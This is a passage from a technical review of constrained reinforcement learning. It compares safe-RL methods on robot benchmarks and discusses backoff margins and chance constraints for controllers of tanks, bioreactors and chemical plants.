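The alternative proposed by Wagner and colleagues, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. They set this share, the *safety bias*, to 0.75. Suppose the best step for the reward would raise the cost by 1, while the best step for safety would lower it by 2. The update must then lower the cost by 1.5. The program mixes the two steps, with a weight $\mu$ on the safety step such that

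$$2\mu-(1-\mu)=1.5$$

which gives $\mu=5/6$. The remaining sixth of the update serves the reward. In the doorway example, the robot can learn to avoid the hazard without first learning to stay out of the room.

Wagner and colleagues prove that, for finite problems with exact updates, the method converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best return among policies with that cost. The practical version relies on estimates and does not reach zero cost on the harder tasks. It completed 98 to 100 per cent of episodes safely on the Circle and velocity tasks, but only 66 to 79 per cent on Goal and Push. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when using such a policy.

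SB-TRPO usually combined safety and reward better than the other methods, but part of its lead comes from the zero budget. Wagner and colleagues also ran four of the existing methods with a budget of 15. On the Goal task with the simpler of two robots, an early Lagrangian method called RCPO was safe in 85 per cent of episodes with a budget of zero, but earned almost no reward. With a budget of 15, it was safe in 71 per cent of episodes, against 68 per cent for SB-TRPO. Its *safe reward*, which counts the return of every unsafe episode as zero, was then 1.0, against 1.6 for SB-TRPO.

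Safe reward is also a flawed measure when returns are negative, because an unsafe episode then improves the score. CPO's average return on this task was −1.5, but its safe reward was −1.3.

### Twenty-four tasks with a budget of 25

Tomilin and colleagues kept the usual budget and tested ordinary PPO and seven safe learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained the methods for 500 million steps, with ten runs per method and 128 test episodes per policy. Their simulator runs on a graphics processor and completes the whole comparison in two weeks, while Safety Gymnasium would need almost a year.

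Lagrangian PPO was the only method whose average cost met the budget on every task at levels 2 and 3. It exceeded the budget on one level 1 task, with a cost of 25.3, so it met the budget on 23 of the 24 tasks. FOCOPS, a simpler relative of CPO, met it on 20 tasks, Stooke and colleagues' PID method on 19, and the penalty method P3O on 17. CRPO, which improves the reward when the policy is within budget and reduces the cost when it is not, met it on 14.

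These counts make the differences look larger than they are. If we accept an average cost of up to 27, Lagrangian PPO and the PID method pass all 24 tasks, FOCOPS passes 23, and P3O and CRPO pass 21 each.

Lagrangian PPO also earned little reward on the hard tasks. On the hardest Goal task, Lagrangian PPO and P3O both stayed within the budget, but Lagrangian PPO earned 7.0 and P3O earned 56.0. Among methods that stayed within the budget, P3O had the highest reward on eight tasks, FOCOPS on six and Lagrangian PPO on two. In the hardest version of another task, a six-legged robot had to walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. All five of these methods met the budget, but their rewards were between 0.0 and 0.1.

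The plain penalty method subtracts the safety cost from the reward one for one on every task. It met the budget on only 12 tasks, and its average cost ranged from 0.4 for a humanoid with a speed limit to 418 on the hardest Push task.

On the easiest Circle task, the one most like a tank, the penalty nevertheless produced a higher reward than Lagrangian PPO (103.8 against 89.9) and a lower cost (11.9 against 25.3). This was partly luck, because the same penalty led to a cost of 38.1 on the hardest version of the task.

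The low-ceiling task shows that a method can lose more reward than the safety limit requires. At level 2, Lagrangian PPO earned about half as much reward as ordinary PPO but left almost four-fifths of its budget unused. At level 1, it earned 2,719, while an off-policy Lagrangian method earned 4,988 within the budget.

### Estimating cost from pieces of episodes

Fast simulators can force a method to rely on outdated costs. Lim and Yoo run thousands of simulated robots at once and update the policy after every ten steps. If all the robots start together, their episodes end only once every hundred updates. In between, the program has to use costs from episodes run under earlier policies. With 2,000 robots and a budget of 25, CPO ended with an average cost of 55.5 on the Goal task.

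Lim and Yoo therefore start groups of robots at different points in the episode, so that every batch covers all 1,000 steps. The program averages the cost within each of the hundred groups and adds up the averages. If the groups average a cost of 0.27 over their ten steps, the estimate for a whole episode is 27. This change reduced CPO's average cost to 27.1, still slightly over budget.

To get below 25, they add a margin for sampling error to the estimated cost, which works like a backoff. They also add a correction because earlier policies influenced where each robot starts its ten steps, but this correction made little difference. The margin shrinks as the number of robots grows, and so does its effect on the reward:

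| Robots | Cost without margin | Cost with margin | Reward without margin | Reward with margin |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 27.1 | 13.9 | 14.6 | 7.6 |
| 4,000 | 26.3 | 20.0 | 17.3 | 13.4 |
| 8,000 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 18.8 |
| 32,000 | 25.1 | 23.1 | 23.8 | 23.4 |

The margin cuts the reward by almost half with 2,000 robots, but by less than 2 per cent with 32,000. The loss with 2,000 robots therefore comes more from uncertainty about the cost than from the limit itself. In some tests where a neural network predicted the cost, the margin did not keep the cost below 25, because it does not account for the network's errors.

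### Results from the three studies

The table shows one task from each study. The percentages of reward given up can be compared only within a study, because each study has a different baseline. The baseline is the highest return of any method for Wagner and colleagues, ordinary PPO for Tomilin and colleagues, and CPO without a margin for Lim and Yoo.

| Study and task | Method | What it limits | Safety achieved | Reward given up |
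|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Wagner and colleagues, Goal | SB-TRPO | Average cost, aiming at 0 | 68% of episodes safe | 67% |
| | CPO | Average cost, budget 0 | 86% of episodes safe | All |
| | Lagrangian TRPO | Average cost, budget 0 | 79% of episodes safe | 98% |
| | Lagrangian PPO | Average cost, budget 0 | 47% of episodes safe | 61% |
| | FOCOPS | Average cost, budget 0 | 34% of episodes safe | 10% |
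| Tomilin and colleagues, easiest Circle | Plain penalty | Nothing directly | Average cost 11.9 | 18% |
| | Lagrangian PPO | Average cost, budget 25 | Average cost 25.3 | 29% |
| | PID Lagrangian PPO | Average cost, budget 25 | Average cost 21.8 | 29% |
| | P3O | Average cost, budget 25 | Average cost 29.0 | 24% |
| | FOCOPS | Average cost, budget 25 | Average cost 32.5 | 30% |
| | CRPO | Average cost, budget 25 | Average cost 24.7 | 10% |
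| | Sauté | Total cost of every run, budget 25 | Average cost 46.0 | 5% |
| Lim and Yoo, Goal, 8,000 robots | CPO | Average cost, budget 25 | Average cost 27.0 | Reference |
| | CPO with margin | Average cost, budget 25 less a margin | Average cost 21.2 | 11% |

### Why the rankings disagree

A budget of 25 is stricter on tasks with longer episodes. Tomilin and colleagues apply it to episodes of between 200 and 2,000 steps. If each unsafe step counts as 1 toward the budget, a robot may be unsafe in one step out of eight in the shortest episodes but only one out of eighty in the longest. On three of the 24 tasks, even ordinary PPO stays within the budget, so those tasks do not test safety.

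Methods can also rank differently by average cost than by the share of safe episodes. On a swimming task with a speed limit, P3O had a lower average cost than SB-TRPO (0.22 against 0.87) but completed fewer episodes safely (88 against 98 per cent). The effect of a larger cost budget also depends on the task. When Wagner and colleagues raised CPO's budget from 0 to 15, the share of safe episodes fell from 86 to 69 per cent on the Goal task, but from 99 to 0.1 per cent on the swimming task. A swimmer can use up its budget by going slightly too fast in every episode.

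Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. In the main results of Tomilin and colleagues, FOCOPS earned 64.3 on the easiest Push task and Lagrangian PPO earned 26.6. They then reduced PPO's *clip* from 0.3 to 0.1. This setting limits how much one update can change the policy and has nothing to do with safety, but with the lower value Lagrangian PPO earned 81.2 within the budget, well above FOCOPS.

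Sootla and colleagues' method, Sauté, kept every test run within its limit on their pendulum task, but it met the budget on only six of the 24 tasks here. Tomilin and colleagues used a penalty of only 1 for exceeding the budget. Raising it to 20 on the easiest Goal task reduced the cost from 93.6 to 12.2, but also reduced the reward from 34.6 to −11.2. Neither penalty gives a useful policy, so Sauté may be hard to tune for this task, but its low rank also reflects the penalty of 1.

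Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Wagner and colleagues tried several values of the safety bias and left the other methods at their library's default settings. Hazra and colleagues chose a different value of $\alpha$, which controls their method's bonus for caution, for each of three groups of tasks.

Results for FOCOPS on speed-limit tasks vary widely between studies. Hazra and colleagues found that it earned high returns with two running robots but did not meet the budget. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, it kept a humanoid well within the limit, but the robot earned only 228, compared with 2,443 with Lagrangian PPO. Wagner and colleagues found that it kept a hopping robot safe in nearly every episode and earned slightly more than SB-TRPO. These results do not contradict each other, because the robots, budgets and software differed,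 but FOCOPS would rank differently depending on which study was used.

Some differences are probably due to chance. Tomilin and colleagues repeated their level 1 training with up to 20 random seeds (different random starting conditions). The margin of error was about 90 per cent of the average result with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30 per cent with 20 seeds. A small margin can also be misleading, because on two tasks three runs happened to give similar results and the margin widened with further runs.

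A policy's cost at the end of training does not show how many violations came before. Tomilin and colleagues measure these by the average excess over the budget, as a share of the budget. For example, if the budget is 25 and the cost is 50 for half of training and 20 for the rest, the score is 0.5. P3O learned fastest on average, but it had the most violations of four methods on every level 1 task where any occurred, except Circle. On the speed-limited humanoid, its score was above 1, although its final cost was within the budget. The PID method had fewer violations than Lagrangian PPO on every task where either had any, as its designers intended.

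The ranking can also depend on when training stops if the cost swings around the limit. Liu and colleagues report that their guidance for off-policy learners reduced both violations and swings in cost on Safety Gymnasium tasks, with equal or better returns. A single measurement at the end of training might not show that improvement.

### A comparison that would settle the ranking

For a fair comparison, researchers would give every method the same number of tuning runs and then retrain it with at least ten new seeds. They would train each method with several budgets, and the plain penalty with several weights, and measure each policy's average return and share of safe episodes. They could then compare the returns of equally safe policies, such as those that complete 99 per cent of episodes without a violation. This would remove the advantage a method gains from a budget that happens to suit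 it.

The tests would need many more episodes than usual, because a policy that completes 128 episodes without a violation may still have a risk of up to about 2.3 per cent per episode, at 95 per cent confidence. Violations during training would need a separate score. To be useful for process control, the tasks should also include a disturbance that varies at every step and a level that drifts when the controller does nothing.

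A simulator as fast as that of Tomilin and colleagues makes it practical to compare the methods at several safety levels. A method that earned the most reward at every level would rank first. If the ranking changed with the level, the best choice would depend on the user's risk threshold. For example, a plant that accepts one violation in a thousand runs might need a different method from one that accepts one in ten.

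## How the methods fare on tanks, reactors and plants

Process engineers have stricter requirements than the benchmark tasks test. According to the survey by Bloor and colleagues, plants typically need limits to hold at every time step, both in training and in use, whereas most constrained learning methods limit only an average, and only for the finished policy. They also find a persistent gap between success in simulation and industrial use, and suggest that the amount of data these methods need may explain it.

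Much of the process control research on limits aims to satisfy chance constraints, which fall between limits on an average and guarantees at every step. Its main tool is the *backoff*, a margin by which the designer tightens a limit so that the true limit holds with the desired probability.

### Finding the right margin

Suppose the feed tank's level must stay below 0.75 in at least 95 per cent of runs. This example leaves out the lower limit. A program first trains a policy with the true limit and simulates 1,000 runs. The highest level in each run averages 0.75, so about half the runs break the limit. The level stays below 0.78 in 950 of the runs. The first estimate of the backoff is 0.78 minus the average of 0.75, or 0.03.

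The program then retrains the policy with a limit of 0.72 and simulates another 1,000 runs. Of these, 48 exceed 0.75, which is just under 5 per cent, but the true risk could easily be higher than that. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is at most 5 per cent, the user can accept no more than 38 violations in 1,000 runs. The program therefore widens the margin to 0.033, retrains the policy, counts 35 violations and stops.

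The margin must be wider when the level varies more. If the tank's outflows are fixed in advance, the standard deviation of the level is 0.019 after four steps and 0.061 after fourteen, so keeping the chance of a violation at 5 per cent would take margins of about 0.03 and 0.10. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, therefore calculate a margin for every limit at every time step, then multiply all the margins for one limit by the same factor. To find the factor, they fit a Gaussian process to the results so far and use it to choose the next value to try. Their examples needed at most 13 rounds.

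Within each round, the learner receives a fixed penalty for exceeding the tightened limit. The program measures the resulting risk and corrects it by moving the limit, so the exact size of the penalty matters less. This addresses the usual objection to penalties, which is that the user cannot tell what risk they will produce.

However, the measurement applies only to the simulator, and choosing among several policies makes its confidence level too optimistic. Petsagkourakis and colleagues also use a stopping rule that is looser than their theorem, since it accepts a policy with a lower confidence bound of 0.98 when the target is 0.99. The user should therefore test the final policy on new runs.

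### Backoffs in simulated reactors

Petsagkourakis and colleagues tested backoffs on a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a pigment used in food and cosmetics. The controller sets the light and the supply of nitrate. The nitrate concentration must stay below 800 milligrams per litre, and the ratio of pigment to biomass also has an upper limit. They trained the policy with policy gradients, once using known equations with uncertain parameters and once using a Gaussian process model learned from eight runs.

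*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) applies a form of Q-learning to the same bioreactor. One neural network predicts the return of an action, and a separate network for each limit predicts the largest excess over that limit at any later time. The controller looks for the action with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted excess, plus the backoff, is at most zero. Like reachability analysis, this method takes account of violations several steps ahead, but it needs the backoff because it relies on learned predictions.

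The second plant was a semi-batch reactor, which received its raw material gradually during a four-hour run. One of its reactions gave off heat. The temperature had to stay below 420 kelvin and the volume below 800 litres.

The table shows the share of simulated runs that broke any limit, and how much the backoffs reduced the amount of product. Petsagkourakis and colleagues used 1,000 test runs, and Pan and colleagues used 400 for the bioreactor.

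| Study and plant | Violations permitted | Without backoffs | With backoffs | Product lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, bioreactor, known equations | 1% | 49% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, bioreactor, learned model | 5% | 76% | 3% | 10.5% |
| Pan and colleagues, bioreactor | 1% | 82% | 1% | 1.8% |
| Pan and colleagues, semi-batch reactor | 10% | 44% | 9% | 21.8% |

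The backoffs met the target every time, but the loss in performance varied widely. On the semi-batch reactor, they reduced the amount of product by more than a fifth, even though the user accepted a violation in one run out of ten.

Both papers favor chance constraints, arguing that a limit "in expectation" fails roughly half the time. This is right if the limit applies to the average level, because about half the runs will be above an average of 0.75. The argument does not hold for a CMDP that counts unsafe steps, where a small enough budget also limits the risk.

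### Learning the model from a few batches

Simulating thousands of runs requires a model, and for many biological processes engineers have no reliable equations. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, built a model from 32 batches of data. Their process uses microalgae to make lutein, another pigment, and the controller makes six decisions, one every 24 hours. The model is a Gaussian process. They use the uncertainty in its predictions to set the initial margins and to penalize the controller for entering conditions where that uncertainty is high.

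The trained policy then ran on a second simulator, which stood in for the real process and had also generated the 32 batches. All 500 test runs stayed within the three limits. This result rules out a risk above about 0.006 at 95 per cent confidence, but confirming the target risk of 0.001 would take more runs.

The learned controller made almost the same decisions in every run. Mowbray and colleagues interpret this as robustness to random variation. The similarity also suggests that the controller hardly used its measurements, so a fixed plan with suitable margins might have done as well. The fixed plans in their comparison had no margins, and they scored about 9 per cent higher than the learned controller on the process objective but stayed within the limits in only 5 to 7 per cent of runs.

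### An uneven contest with predictive control

*Model predictive control* is the standard advanced method in the process industries. The controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action, measures the result and plans again. It can include limits directly in the plan.

It did badly in these studies. Pan and colleagues found that it broke a limit in 53 per cent of runs on the bioreactor and 66 per cent on the semi-batch reactor. In the lutein study it stayed within the limits in only 15 per cent of runs. It scored 11.6 on the process objective, compared with 15.2 for the learned controller, mainly because it often failed to find a plan that met all the limits.

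But these predictive controllers planned as if every uncertain parameter had its average value, and they had no safety margin. Engineers can also tighten a predictive controller's limits, and such backoffs were already common in *stochastic* model predictive control, which accounts for uncertainty, before they were used in reinforcement learning. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their comparison does not represent the state of the art.

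Pan and colleagues tested their learner without backoffs. On the bioreactor, it broke a limit in 82 per cent of runs, far more often than predictive control did, so most of the safety there came from the backoff margin, which a predictive controller could have had too. On the semi-batch reactor, the learner had fewer violations than predictive control (44 against 66 per cent) but made about 5 per cent less product.

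On the semi-batch reactor, the learned controller took about 0.03 seconds per decision, while the predictive controller took 0.4 seconds. The difference has no practical value there because the reactor needs a decision only every 24 minutes. It could matter for a fast process, or for a plant so large that planning takes minutes.

### Four test processes in PC-Gym

A shared set of test processes makes such comparisons easier to repeat. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) describes four. In a stirred reactor, the controller adjusts the cooling water to hold a concentration at its target. In an extraction column with five stages, it adjusts the flows of liquid and gas. In a crystalliser, it adjusts the temperature to influence the size of the crystals. In the fourth process, which has the same arrangement of four tanks on which Yin and colleagues tested their learned filter, it uses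 two pumps to hold the levels of the lower tanks.

The table compares PPO and two off-policy methods, soft actor-critic and DDPG, with a predictive controller. It shows how far each learner's median return fell short of the controller's, after scaling. A value of zero would mean the two were equally good.

| Process | DDPG | Soft actor-critic | PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stirred reactor | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
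| Extraction column | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.474 |
| Crystalliser | 0.304 | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| Four tanks | 0.950 | 0.579 | 0.743 |

The learners came close to the predictive controller on the reactor but did worst on the tanks, where soft actor-critic and DDPG kept some levels far from their targets. The comparison favored the predictive controller, which had a perfect model and knew all future disturbances, as no real controller does. Each learner also trained for only 50,000 steps, with default settings and one random seed. Bloor and colleagues, who developed PC-Gym, considered that a large number of steps for these tasks, but Tomilin and colleagues trained their simulated robots for 500 million.

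These tests had no limits on the state. A user can add limits as a list of variables and bounds. The software reports each violation, and the learning method can use these reports in any way. The general problem statement in *PC-Gym* gives each limit its own permitted probability of violation at each time step. The suggested measure of safety, the probability of any violation during the run, is stricter.

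In the one example with limits, the reactor's temperature had to stay between 321 and 327 kelvin. Without a penalty, DDPG steered the reactor toward the target concentration but overshot the temperature range. With a penalty proportional to the overshoot, the reported violation probability fell from 0.0727 to 0.0003. The predictive controller had no violations.

These numbers cannot be the share of runs with a violation, as the paper defines them, because the test had only 50 runs and any such share would be a multiple of 0.02. They do match the share of time steps with a violation. The 50 runs of 60 steps make 3,000 steps, and 218 and 1 violations out of 3,000 give exactly the two reported values. If this is the explanation, the penalised controller broke the limit in one of the 50 runs, and its estimated risk would be 0.02, about 60 times the reported figure.

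Another experiment varied the temperature of the reactor's feed, which ranged from 330 to 370 kelvin during training. Within that range, soft actor-critic performed better than DDPG. At 375 kelvin, 5 degrees above the range, soft actor-critic reacted too strongly and the reactor temperature spiked, while the more cautious DDPG controller did better. This was a single test, but a backoff tuned on feeds of up to 370 kelvin would have the same weakness, because no simulated run would have shown the spike.

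### Where a simple controller wins

Even simple conventional controllers can do well. *Reinforcement learning in process control* (Mageli, 2019), a master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared learned controllers with proportional ones in simulations of one, two or six tanks in a row, each feeding the next. A proportional controller changes the valve opening in proportion to the distance between the tank's level and its target. The tanks were 10 metres tall, and their levels had to stay between 4 and 6 metres while the inflow varied at random.

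In the test, every controller kept every level within range. The proportional controllers generally kept the levels closer to the target of 5 metres and moved the valves more smoothly. Many of the learned controllers jumped between a few valve openings, which made the levels swing and passed the disturbance on to the next tank. A feed tank controlled this way would fail to absorb disturbances, which is its main purpose, even if it never overflowed.

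Mageli mainly blames the reward, which was the same anywhere between 4 and 6 metres and did not discourage large valve movements. The proportional controllers had a similar problem at first, because automatic tuning to minimise deviation from the target made them too aggressive. Mageli then chose gentler settings by hand, which meant changing one number per tank. The learned controllers would have needed a new reward, probably a record of past valve positions as an extra input, and retraining.

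The test used one fixed sequence of inflows, so it shows how smoothly the controllers worked but not how likely each was to break a limit. A proportional controller would have more trouble with Geibel and Wysotzki's feed tank, where the level has to be low before a surge that can be predicted only from the time. A learned controller can anticipate that surge, but so could a predictive controller that knew the average inflows.

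### Handing the limits to another layer

Several recent designs use a separate component to enforce the limits instead of relying on the main policy. Bloor and colleagues describe a two-level system from 2025 in which a learned policy chooses an economical production schedule, and a predictive controller below it keeps the process within its limits. Tonini and colleagues use a safety layer in a similar way, and Yin and colleagues use a learned filter.

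The survey recommends using proven controllers to maintain stability and learning to adjust their targets as prices and demand change, at least for processes that engineers understand well. Learning would then add economic value without having to make the process safer.

According to the survey, there is more scope for learning control directly from data when a process is poorly understood. Predictive control is weakest on these processes because it lacks a good model. Backoffs also need a good model, since they require thousands of realistic simulated runs. Mowbray and colleagues' approach could help if a few dozen real batches were enough to build the model, but they have shown this only with simulated batches.

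### Learned controllers on real equipment

Learned controllers have also run on real equipment. The survey describes one that regulated acidity in an open photobioreactor, where algae grow in sunlight and the weather constantly disturbs the process. It first learned to imitate an existing PID controller from that controller's records, then kept learning every day on the running system. It followed the target more closely and with less control effort. Another project, which controlled the temperature of an industrial distillation column, also started from historical data and then continued learning for use on the plant. The reported benefits concern performance in normal operation, not how often the controllers would break a limit.

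In 2022 the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced that a learned controller had run a distillation column at a JSR plant for 35 days. The claim comes from a supplier and its customer rather than an independent source, but if accurate, it is good evidence that a learned controller can run a real column for weeks.

A month without incident at a plant is limited evidence about the controller's risk, because plants normally have alarms, operators and automatic shutdown systems that act independently of the controller and may be partly responsible. To credit the controller, we would need to know which limits it handled itself and how often an operator or another system intervened. Even 35 separate day-long runs without a violation would only rule out a daily risk above about 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

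Old plant records cannot easily supply the missing evidence. The usual way to evaluate a new policy on old data is to weight each recorded run according to how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. Most industrial controllers always take the same action in the same situation, so if the old controller set an outflow of 0.80 and the new one would have chosen 0.85, the run gets a weight of zero. Bloor and colleagues add that equipment wears and operating conditions change, so old records may no longer describe the plant.

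### What a plant trial would have to measure

A useful trial would compare a learned controller with a predictive controller, both with margins. Engineers would tune both sets of margins on the same data and simulator, for the same permitted risk. They would assign batches to the controllers at random, so that changes in raw materials or weather affected both alike. The shutdown systems would stay on throughout, and every intervention by them or by an operator would count against the controller running at the time.

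Comparing two controllers by counting violations alone would take a long time. If one breaks a limit in 5 per cent of batches and the other in 1 per cent, a trial needs about 280 batches with each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At one batch a day, the trial would last a year and a half.

Engineers could learn more from each batch in the trial by recording how close the process came to its limits. Suppose a reactor's peak temperature varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. If the peaks follow a normal distribution, a 5 per cent risk of exceeding the limit requires an average peak 6.6 degrees below it. A controller that halved the standard deviation could run 3.3 degrees closer to the limit at the same risk, and might produce more. About twenty batches with each controller would usually be enough to detect such a large difference. They would not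 reveal rare faults, such as an overreaction to an unusually hot feed, so engineers would have to test for those in a simulator.

The same measurements would show whether the simulator can be trusted. If peak temperatures vary more in the plant than in the simulated runs, the margins are too narrow for both controllers. Learned constraint handling would be worth using if it yielded more product than predictive control without causing more violations or interventions. Fermentation would be a good process on which to look for that advantage, because engineers often lack the accurate equations that predictive control needs.
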